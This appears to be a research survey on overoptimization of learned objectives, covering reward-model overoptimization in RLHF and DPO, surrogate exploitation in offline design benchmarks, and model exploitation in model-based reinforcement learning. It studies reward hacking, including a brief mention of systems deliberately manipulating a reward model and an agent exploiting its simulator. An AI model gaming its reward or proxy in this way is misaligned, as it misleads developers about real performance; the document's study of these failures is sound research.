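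Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may not hold for systems capable of manipulating the reward model on purpose, which their own models were not.

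Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did before reaching a given gold score or overoptimizing. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score then reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed part of this with human judges. Labelers rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same average reward, although the PPO policy was further from the initial one.

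The result about the KL penalty most challenges standard practice, which relies on the penalty to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A policy held at a certain distance by a strong penalty had the same gold score as an unpenalized policy had when it passed that distance, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At any given distance, the penalty also raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores.

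A penalty can still be useful because it makes training settle at some distance instead of continuing past the peak, but the developer has to know which distance to aim for. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so all of their runs were constrained to some degree.

Collecting new labels between runs should move the peak outward. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final gold score of

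R(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d + β_RL · log k)

The extra term equals β_RL · d · log k. Under these assumptions, k rounds that each stop at their own peak would gain k times as much as one round. The gain cannot keep growing with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail when the rounds become too short. They derived this result from the formula and did not test it with repeated rounds of training.

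### The limits of a synthetic truth

The gold model made the measurements affordable, but it also removed several difficulties of real RLHF. Unlike human labels, its labels contained no noise. Its scores were also the true objective by definition, so the experiment could not capture raters who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

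The gold model and the proxies belonged to the same GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models are substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score rises along with the proxy score, which looks like an improvement. The measured curves therefore probably understate how soon and how far human approval would fall.

One sample prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of n answers. At n = 10 it picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score on this prompt did not follow the smooth curve, which appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also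 scored the pothole sentence above the sponge, although people who know the riddle would choose the sponge.

Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with human labelers, which is the best reason to believe that the curve is more than an artifact of the gold model. Their measurements support the shape of the curve, but not the values of Gao and colleagues' coefficients, which depend on the models, the data and what is used as ground truth.

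### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π₀(x | q) by e^(f̂(q, x)/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

f̂(q, x) = β · log(π(x | q) / π₀(x | q)) + a constant for each prompt

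Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some implicit reward. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put this expression into the usual loss for reward models:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(x⁺ | q) / π₀(x⁺ | q)) − β · log(π(x⁻ | q) / π₀(x⁻ | q)))

Minimizing L changes the policy directly, without sampling from it or using reinforcement learning, so an optimizer might seem to have nothing to exploit.

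In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven values of β for each model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with weak KL constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot be the cause of the decline.

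The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest held up better. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fit about as well, so these data are not enough to choose between the two laws.

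These methods fit the definition of overoptimization only by analogy. Their implicit reward changes with the policy, so there is no fixed f̂ whose score keeps rising, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined here. They measured the fall in the true value, using GPT-4 in place of human judges.

Their explanation is that comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under π₀. One labeler preferred the first answer to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and the data contain no other comparisons. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives them 50 percent each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1 percent each and the third answer 98 percent, although no labeler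 has seen the third answer. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many such solutions exist. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relationship to the quality of the policy's summaries. For IPO, they found a weak relationship, which disappeared among models of the same size. These findings are evidence against relying on validation loss to predict policy quality, for which Gao and colleagues had found weak support with separate reward models.

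### Overoptimization as distribution shift

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the distribution shift between π₀'s answers and the current policy's as the central problem. They assume that no choice of parameters lets the reward model reproduce human preferences exactly. The best parameters for π₀'s answers then generally differ from the best parameters for the current policy's answers, and even unlimited comparisons of π₀'s answers would not remove this difference.

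Their remedy reuses the old comparisons with new weights. When the current policy is π, each comparison counts in the training loss in proportion to

w = π(x⁺ | q) · π(x⁻ | q) / (π₀(x⁺ | q) · π₀(x⁻ | q))

Pairs that the current policy π is likely to produce get more weight, and the weighted average over π₀'s pairs equals, in expectation, the plain average over π's pairs. The developer alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model with these weights, without collecting new labels. At each stage, the developer also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from π₀.

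The tests used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters as the ground truth to measure how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer. The right-hand column gives the results with three stages of training.

| Model and task | Standard reinforcement learning | With the corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
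| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, short chatbot answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chatbot answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the weights may not account for most of them. In a separate comparison on Pythia 1B, standard training had a win rate of 59.6 percent and the full method 71.7 percent. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5 percent, about two-thirds of the improvement, although each figure comes from a single run.

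The weighting was also very weak in practice. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the loss, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the new policy as under π₀ then counts only about 1.1 times as much as a pair equally likely under both. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of answers that are missing from the comparisons. The diagnosis of distribution shift doesn't depend on whether this remedy works, and it fits the early finding that fresh labels prevent persistent exploitation.

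### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. Their ceiling on the gain is roughly √(2 · min(K, log(pM))), where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of responses that suit the prompt. They also showed that a gain of the same order is achievable, using a construction that picks about √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and selects the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt.

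The researchers took 1,000 prompts that people had given to chatbots, drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare the answers in pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on growing portions of these data, starting from 600 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and recorded the proxy's highest average gold score at any n.

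These peaks followed a straight line in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, the line explained 99.2 percent of the variance, against 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M. But a line in log M explained 99.0 percent, and no test could distinguish it from the proposed law. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) only grows from 2.5 to 3.6, so it is almost linear in log M over that range. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels were free of noise. Adding realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, lowered the fit to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent.

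Each fit had a free intercept, so the experiment tested how the peak grows with data but not the size of the gain that the theorem predicts. Because every point is already the best over n, the fits concern only the log M part of the formula, not the K part.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget K close to log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons on one prompt inform the choice on another. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, this gives n ≈ 2.7 · pM, so the number of samples should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the budget would be 8 nats, or about 8,000 samples. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, though, so the rule is more useful for deciding how the budget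 should grow with the data than for setting its value. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the recommended budget by only 0.7 nats.

In the proof, the learned objective is the average true value given the data, so its scores are correct on average for every policy. Extra optimization cannot lower the true value, and the gain levels off. The theorem therefore does not support the warning against a larger optimization budget. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from ways a trained reward model differs from this ideal.

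### Learned rewards in current training

Aouad and colleagues still describe post-training as typically involving a learned reward, either in a separate model or implicit in the policy, but they don't break this down by laboratory. They tested their law only by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed pool, and they name testing it with human preferences and actual policy training as the next steps.

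Developers also train models using checkable answers, written rubrics and the judgments of other language models. The experiments with learned rewards provide little evidence about these methods. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 only to grade finished policies. In one test, Ackermann and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, both to label the comparisons and to grade the results, but they trained the policy against a reward model fitted to those labels rather than against the judge itself. Three stages of their method raised the win rate from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

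Stiennon and colleagues tested one reward that was not learned, ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. They used it to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries and asked labelers to judge the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with their reward models.

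## Exploitation of surrogates in offline design

Experiments on RLHF need a gold model because human approval is too expensive to measure thousands of times. In some engineering problems, a computer can look up or simulate the true objective, so researchers can directly measure how it changes when a search optimizes a surrogate.

### Designing from old measurements

Offline model-based optimization (offline MBO) searches for the best design using only a fixed dataset of designs and their measured values. An algorithm A takes the dataset D and returns a design x̂ = A(D). The algorithm is scored by the design's true value, f(x̂), which is measured only after the search ends.

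Offline design problems arise where past records are plentiful but new tests are expensive or dangerous. A protein engineer has to synthesize each candidate before measuring it, and a robot builder has to construct each body. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) also mention computer architectures and aircraft in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Kim and colleagues add neural network design, where every test requires training another network.

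*Design-Bench* explains how a search can beat the best design in the data without new measurements when the objective is a sum of contributions from separate parts. Suppose one recorded protein has a first half worth 5 and a second half worth 1, and another has halves worth 1 and 5. Both total 6. A surrogate that has learned what each half contributes will give a protein combining the two better halves a score of 10. Real parts interact, so the prediction may be wrong, but the search has to take some such risk to improve on the data.

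### Gradient ascent off the data

After fitting f̂ by regression, the plain method changes the design in whatever direction raises the prediction fastest:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η · ∇f̂(x_t)

Here ∇f̂ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the design and η is the step size. DNA and protein designs are sequences of letters rather than numbers, so the search adjusts the log-probability of each letter at each position. The standard implementation in *Design-Bench* starts from the 128 best designs in the data and takes 200 steps.

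The method works poorly when working designs fill only a small part of a large space. Most settings of a robot's 60 body parameters produce a robot that can barely move. When the benchmark's developers drew 3,200 designs at random for several tasks, they generally scored below the best design in the data. Regression on recorded designs shows how the objective varies among working designs, but provides little information about the other designs a search may reach.

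For example, suppose a design has one useful parameter u and another, v, that has to stay near zero, so that f = u − 10v². Every design in the data has v = 0, so the surrogate f̂ = u + cv fits the data perfectly for any c, and the regression can't correct a bad value. If c = 0.5, gradient ascent from u = v = 0 moves v half as far as u, so when u = s the prediction is 1.25s and the true value is s − 2.5s². The true value peaks at 0.1 when s = 0.2 and returns to zero at s = 0.4. At s = 1 it is −1.5, while the surrogate predicts 1.25. With 50 parameters like v, the true value peaks at only 0.002.

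The true objective can also change abruptly. In a task to design the body of a four-legged robot called D'Kitty, turning one front leg slightly can ruin a good design. A smooth surrogate can easily miss such a drop in performance, even when it is fitted to about 15,000 designs, as it is in this task.

### Scores on Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* has eight main tasks from biology, materials science, robotics and neural network design. For most of them, it withholds the best designs from the training data so that a search has better designs to find. It removes the top half of the DNA sequences in the task TF Bind 8, for example, and the top 40 percent of the robot bodies. It rescales the true scores so that 0 is the worst design in the full dataset and 1 is the best, so a score above 1 means that a search found a better design than any in the full dataset.

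Each method proposes 128 designs. The benchmark evaluates all of them with the true objective and reports the score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. The table gives the results of plain gradient ascent on the five tasks that later studies have mostly used.

| Task | What the search varies | Source of the true score | Best design in the training data | Best of 128 proposals | Median proposal |
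|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 8 letters of DNA | Complete measurements | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| TF Bind 10 | 10 letters of DNA | Complete measurements | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Superconductor | Amounts of 86 elements | Learned model | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Ant | 60 body parameters | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty | 56 body parameters | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |

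On Ant, where the aim is to design a simulated robot's body so that it runs fast, the search made good designs worse. It started from the best designs in the data, one of which scored 0.565, but the best of the 128 designs it ended with scored 0.293 on average. On TF Bind 8, where the aim is to find a DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein, the same method more than doubled the best score in the data and came close to the highest possible score.

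The difference probably comes from how far the search can get from the training data. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight letters, and the training data contain about half of them. Every sequence is a valid design, and an unseen one is likely to have several neighbors in the data that differ from it by a single letter. The Ant data are about 15,000 points in a 60-dimensional continuous space, clustered around a standard body, so 200 steps can easily take the search far from any training data. The results on TF Bind 10, a problem of the same kind as the eight-letter one, fit this explanation. Its training data cover at most 5 percent of the sequences, and the median proposal is barely better than the best recorded sequence.

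Optimizing a surrogate can therefore work very well when the data cover the space. Ant and TF Bind 8 also differ in other ways, such as how sharply the objective changes, so comparing them can't prove that coverage is the cause. The superconductor task is an apparent counterexample, because plain gradient ascent improves on the data in an 86-dimensional space, but the ground-truth scores in that task come from a learned model.

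### A learned truth and the best of 128

Researchers can't synthesize a new material every time they test an algorithm, so the benchmark uses a random forest to predict a material's critical temperature, the temperature below which it superconducts. Because a random forest averages values from its training examples, it predicts a plausible critical temperature even for a chemical formula that could not exist. It therefore can't penalize a search for proposing impossible materials, whereas a simulator can penalize a robot for falling over.

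Drug-molecule design, another of the eight main tasks, also relies on a random forest. On held-out examples, the rank correlation between the forest's predictions and the measurements was about 0.92 for superconductors but 0.71 for the molecules. Two further tasks, including the fluorescent protein task, used neural networks as the ground truth. The developers left both out of the main set because the methods' scores were nearly the same. On fluorescence, eight of ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865.

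The developers acknowledge that learned truths make the benchmark less realistic. They defend them because of cost and because these models train on more data than the search receives, including better designs. The extra data helps, but the surrogate and the learned truth still train on overlapping measurements and may overrate the same designs. As with a gold reward model, a search that exploits a shared error will appear to have found a real improvement. Of the five tasks in the table, only the superconductor task has this problem.

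Scoring a method by the best of its 128 proposals rewards methods whose results vary widely. Trabucco and colleagues argue that this scoring matches practice, where engineers test a batch of candidates and use the winner. If the true values of the proposals are independent and normally distributed, the best of 128 lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A method with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would then score about 1.04 and beat a method whose designs all have a true value of 0.9.

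On the Ant task, the best design from CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly samples around the best designs it has found, scored 1.214, the highest of any method in *Design-Bench*. Its median design scored −0.045, worse than the worst body in the full dataset. The surrogate was wrong about most of the 128 designs the search proposed, and the top score does not show this. That may not matter much to a laboratory that can test all 128, but it would matter to anyone who has to use the first design the search returns.

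### Keeping the search near known designs

One way to prevent exploitation is to learn what working designs look like and keep the search among them. A generative model trained on the recorded designs can produce new ones and, in many cases, estimate how probable a given design is. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | high value) ∝ p(x) · p(high value | x)

The generative model supplies p(x) and the surrogate supplies the other factor. A design then has to be both plausible and promising.

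Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, turned this formula into an algorithm called CbAS. Their surrogate predicts a probability distribution over the measured value y, so it can estimate the chance that a design exceeds any given threshold. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit a generative model p₀ to the known designs, and make a copy q to serve as the search model.
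2. Draw a batch of designs from q, for instance 100.
3. Score them with the surrogate, and set a threshold γ at a high percentile of the predictions, for instance the 90th.
4. Give each design the weight w = (p₀(x) / q(x)) · P(y ≥ γ | x).
5. Retrain q on the weighted designs, and return to step 2 until the search settles.

The threshold has to rise gradually because excellent designs are too rare to appear in early batches. The ratio p₀/q reduces the weight of designs that are more likely under q than under p₀. Suppose the surrogate gives one design a 20 percent chance of passing the threshold and another a 100 percent chance. The first is equally likely under both models, but the second is 100 times as likely under q as under p₀. Multiplying each probability of passing by p₀/q gives weights of 0.2 and 0.01, so the more plausible first design counts 20 times as much in the next round.

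Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on fluorescent proteins. They fitted a statistical model to 34,256 measured proteins and used its predictions as the ground truth, then trained surrogates on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth. All the surrogates, including an ensemble of 20 networks, were badly biased on brighter proteins. Three methods without a model of plausible designs moved toward proteins with high predicted brightness but low ground-truth brightness. One of them uses the same weights as CbAS but without the ratio p₀/q, so its failure is good evidence that the ratio matters. CbAS reached the highest brightness of the eight methods tested, as judged by the fitted ground-truth model rather than by laboratory measurement.

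Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, keep the data fixed but retrain the surrogate as the search moves. After each update of the search model, the regression weights each recorded design in proportion to q(x)/p₀(x), so the surrogate becomes most accurate around the designs the search now favors. Ackermann and colleagues' correction for reward models uses the same kind of ratio. Fannjiang and Listgarten prove that if the surrogate's predicted distributions are close to the true ones on average over the search model's designs, the predicted chance of success is close to the true chance. However, they have no way to estimate how close the distributions are in practice.

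Their method also quickly reduces the effective sample size, which they measure as (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². If 20 of 5,000 designs share nearly all the weight, the surrogate is in effect learning from 20 examples. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them more even but weakens the correction. Fannjiang and Listgarten report that retraining usually helped and never hurt. In *Design-Bench*, however, adding their method to CbAS raised the score on two of eight tasks and lowered it on six, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

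Kumar and Levine's *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (2019) trains a generative model that does the reverse of a surrogate: it takes a score and random noise and returns a design likely to have that score. The designer requests a high score, searching over that one number instead of thousands of design parameters, and relies on the generative model to keep the design plausible. But the designer must still choose how high a score to request, and few or no examples exist at the top of the range.

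These methods solve much of the problem on Ant, where CbAS scored 0.876, but they depend on how well the generative model captures the working designs. In another task, the designs are the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. The best controller in the data scored 1.0 and plain gradient ascent scored about the same, but CbAS scored 0.141 and the inversion network 0.424. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that modeling the whole set of valid designs can be harder than the original problem requires. They instead train the surrogate itself to give low scores to designs the search might exploit.

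Staying near the data also limits the possible gain, as Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, show for problems with several objectives. The target in such problems is the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Let s be the average squared distance from a set of designs' objective values to the front. They prove that

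s(new designs) ≥ s(data) − d(new designs, data)

where d measures how far the new designs' values have moved from those in the data. A generative model that reproduces the data perfectly has d = 0 and makes no progress at all.

On each of eight mathematical test problems, the best generative method ended further from the Pareto front than the best evolutionary search on a surrogate. On one problem, the distance was 0.29 for the generative method and 0.01 for the evolutionary search. When Holly and colleagues removed the best designs from the data in stages, the average distance rose from 0.33 to 0.46 for generative methods and from 0.11 to 0.17 for evolutionary ones. These test problems have simple formulas, so trusting a surrogate beyond its data is probably safer here than it would be with proteins or robots.

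### Ranking designs instead of predicting values

Researchers have recently questioned whether surrogates should be trained by regression. A surrogate can identify the best design if it ranks designs correctly, even when its predicted values are far off. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested how much prediction error matters. On each of five tasks, they trained five kinds of surrogate eight times each, measured each surrogate's squared error on high-scoring designs withheld from training, and used it to search for new designs. They then compared the surrogates' ranking by error with their ranking by the quality of the final design.

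They did the same with a measure of ordering, which is the share of the surrogate's top k designs that belong to the true top k, averaged over all k. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the final result. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the surrogates perfectly, and 0 would mean that it is useless for ranking them.

| Task | Squared error | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
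| Ant | 0.161 | 0.257 |
| D'Kitty | 0.243 | 0.503 |
| Superconductor | −0.116 | 0.101 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.239 | 0.520 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.573 | −0.087 |

A surrogate's squared error was a poor predictor of the quality of the designs it produced, and on three tasks surrogates with lower error tended to give worse designs. How well a surrogate ranked designs was a better predictor on every task, but still a weak one, with an average correlation of about 0.26.

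Tan and colleagues then trained surrogates to rank. Their method, RaM, draws 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs each from the data. The more successful of its two main versions turns the measured values in each list into probabilities, pⱼ = e^(yⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(yᵢ), does the same with the predictions to get p̂ⱼ, and minimizes

L = −Σⱼ pⱼ · log p̂ⱼ

High-scoring designs have the largest pⱼ, so mistakes about them add the most to the loss. A ranking loss leaves the scale of the predictions arbitrary, which would make the size of the gradient steps arbitrary too. RaM therefore rescales the predictions to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the search.

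| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| CbAS | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 |
| Inversion network | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.464 | 0.910 | 0.633 |
| RaM | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |

This version of RaM had an average rank of 2.2 among 22 methods, compared with 5.9 for the best competitor. But the ranking loss may not account for most of this improvement. When Tan and colleagues put the same loss into plain gradient ascent and changed nothing else, the Ant score rose only from 0.273 to 0.280. Much of the increase to RaM's 0.949 must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the resampled lists, the rescaled predictions or the search settings.

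RLHF also gives reason to doubt that training a surrogate on comparisons prevents exploitation, since policies overoptimize reward models trained this way. A surrogate can order nearly all pairs of designs correctly and still rank a very poor design highest.

In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why training surrogates to rank designs should help. They define the ranking error as the probability that a surrogate fails to score a near-optimal design above a worse one. For a surrogate trained to rank, they prove that this error is at most the sum of the ranking error on the training data, terms for the surrogate's complexity and the limited sample, and a term for distribution shift. For a surrogate trained by regression, their upper bound is a similar sum based on squared error, multiplied by 8/γ² (800 when γ = 0.1),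 where γ is the smallest gap in true value between near-optimal designs and the rest.

The theorems don't prove that ranking is better, because they compare upper bounds on the errors rather than the errors themselves. The regression bound is also very loose. In a continuous space, designs just inside and just outside the near-optimal set have almost the same value, so γ is practically zero and the bound is uninformative.

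Based on this theory, Lyu and colleagues developed a method called DAR, which trains the surrogate mostly on pairs that contain one high-scoring design and one from the rest of the data. DAR had the best average rank of seven recent methods, 1.6 against 2.6 for RaM, but the comparison used the weaker of RaM's two main versions. The stronger version's published scores are slightly higher than DAR's on Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor, and slightly lower on the two DNA tasks.

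It is also hard for a surrogate to learn to order designs correctly from few measurements. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) first train a surrogate on artificial problems drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random smooth functions, and then adjust it to the small real dataset. They report consistent gains over earlier methods when data are scarce.

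Training surrogates to rank designs doesn't remove their dependence on data coverage. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, the upper bound on ranking error grows with the average distance between near-optimal designs and the data. They take this to mean that no offline method can be reliable when the best designs are far from the data, although a growing upper bound doesn't prove that by itself. Their experiment on a two-dimensional test function gives more direct evidence. They trained surrogates on the worst 60 percent of the designs and measured ranking error at increasing distances from the data. The error rose with distance for regression, RaM and DAR.

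## Exploitation of learned dynamics in model-based reinforcement learning

A surrogate predicts a design's value in one step, but a planner has to apply a dynamics model repeatedly, using each prediction as the next input. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent looks for a policy that does well in such simulations. The predicted value of a policy π is

f̂(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(ŝ₁, a₁) + γ² · r(ŝ₂, a₂) + …]

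Here ŝ₁, ŝ₂ and so on are the predicted states, r is the reward for each state and action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The true value f(π) is the same sum over the states the real system passes through. Simulation reduces the need for real trials, which are slow and wear out robots.

### Exploitation and compounding error

Model exploitation occurs when a policy reaches a high f̂(π) through actions that succeed only in the model. It can happen even if the reward function is correct. Suppose a robot can push an object in 1,000 ways and has to move it as far as possible. The model predicts the distance correctly for 999 pushes, the best of which moves the object 10 cm. For the remaining push it predicts 50 cm, but in reality the object tips over and stays where it is. The model's average error is only 0.05 cm, yet a planner that compares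 all the pushes will always choose the one with the wrong prediction.

Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes over many predicted steps, and it can occur without an optimizer selecting for it. Suppose the tilt of an uncorrected pole grows by 10 percent per time step, but the model predicts 12 percent. From a tilt of 0.01 degrees, the model predicts 0.0112 degrees after one step, when the true tilt is 0.0110. After 50 steps, it predicts 2.9 degrees when the true tilt is 1.2. A planner rewarded for keeping the pole upright does not benefit from this error, because the model makes the task look harder than it is.

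Long simulations make exploitation easier because accumulated errors carry the predicted states away from the data, and a longer plan offers more combinations of actions to search. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes compounding error as especially harmful when a policy trains on simulated paths, because the policy may adapt to the model's flaws.

### Model bias and PILCO

Before "model exploitation" became a common term, roboticists wrote of "model bias". In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) defined it as the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real system closely enough. A few recorded transitions are consistent with many possible dynamics. If the agent picks one of them, it plans as if its predictions were certain, even though they are essentially arbitrary away from the data.

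PILCO instead fits a Gaussian process, which predicts both a mean and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the data. The planner carries this uncertainty forward from step to step and minimizes the expected cost over the states that might result. In one dimension, the cost of ending at distance d from the target is 1 − e^(−d²), with d in suitable units. If a plan's predicted end point has a mean on the target and a standard deviation of 2, its expected cost is 0.67. A plan certain to miss by one unit has a cost of 0.63, so the planner chooses it.

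Far from the target, averaging over uncertainty gives uncertain plans a lower expected cost in PILCO, whereas a pessimistic method would penalize them. If a plan is certain to end three units from the target, its cost is almost 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost falls to 0.88 because the plan might succeed by luck. Favoring uncertain plans is useful when the agent can try them and learn from the result.

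On a real cart with a hanging pendulum, PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. A double pendulum took 60 to 90 seconds. But Gaussian processes need much more computation as the data and the number of state variables grow, so later researchers turned to neural networks, which scale better but more often make wrong predictions with high confidence.

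### An agent that stopped its enemies from firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for the video game VizDoom entirely inside a neural network's simulation of it. In the game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. Another, the dynamics model, learned to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's numbers, along with whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted a 1,088-parameter controller to survive as long as possible in the simulation.

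In early experiments, the search found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the controller had access to the dynamics model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

The researchers tried to remedy this by making the simulation more random. They did so by raising its temperature, which controls how often it draws unlikely outcomes from the predicted distribution. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it on 100 real games.

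| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so every policy scored very well and the search could not tell good policies from bad ones. This failure was not exploitation in the strict sense. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in the simulation. But choosing this temperature from the table requires scores from the real game, which an offline learner would not have.

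### Ensembles of dynamics models

Several networks trained to predict dynamics from the same data should agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) used this to limit exploitation in six simulated robot tasks. The agent alternated between collecting experience in the task environment, usually 3,000 time steps, and improving its policy using the networks' predictions. The networks all trained on the same experience, but with different starting weights and a different order of examples.

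At each simulated step, the method picks one of the networks at random to predict the next state. Suppose each of five networks contains a different false shortcut that takes three consecutive steps. A policy trained on one network can complete that network's shortcut every time. With random switching, an attempt at one network's shortcut succeeds only if that network is picked for all three steps, which happens on average once in 125 attempts. Switching does not help if all five networks share the same shortcut.

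The method also uses the ensemble to determine when to stop training the policy. After every five policy updates, it checks the share of networks in which the policy has improved, and training normally continues only while that share exceeds 70 percent. Performance rose as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, with the largest gains on harder tasks such as Ant and Half Cheetah. The full method needed only about a hundredth of the data to match the best model-free algorithms, which learn from real experience without a dynamics model.

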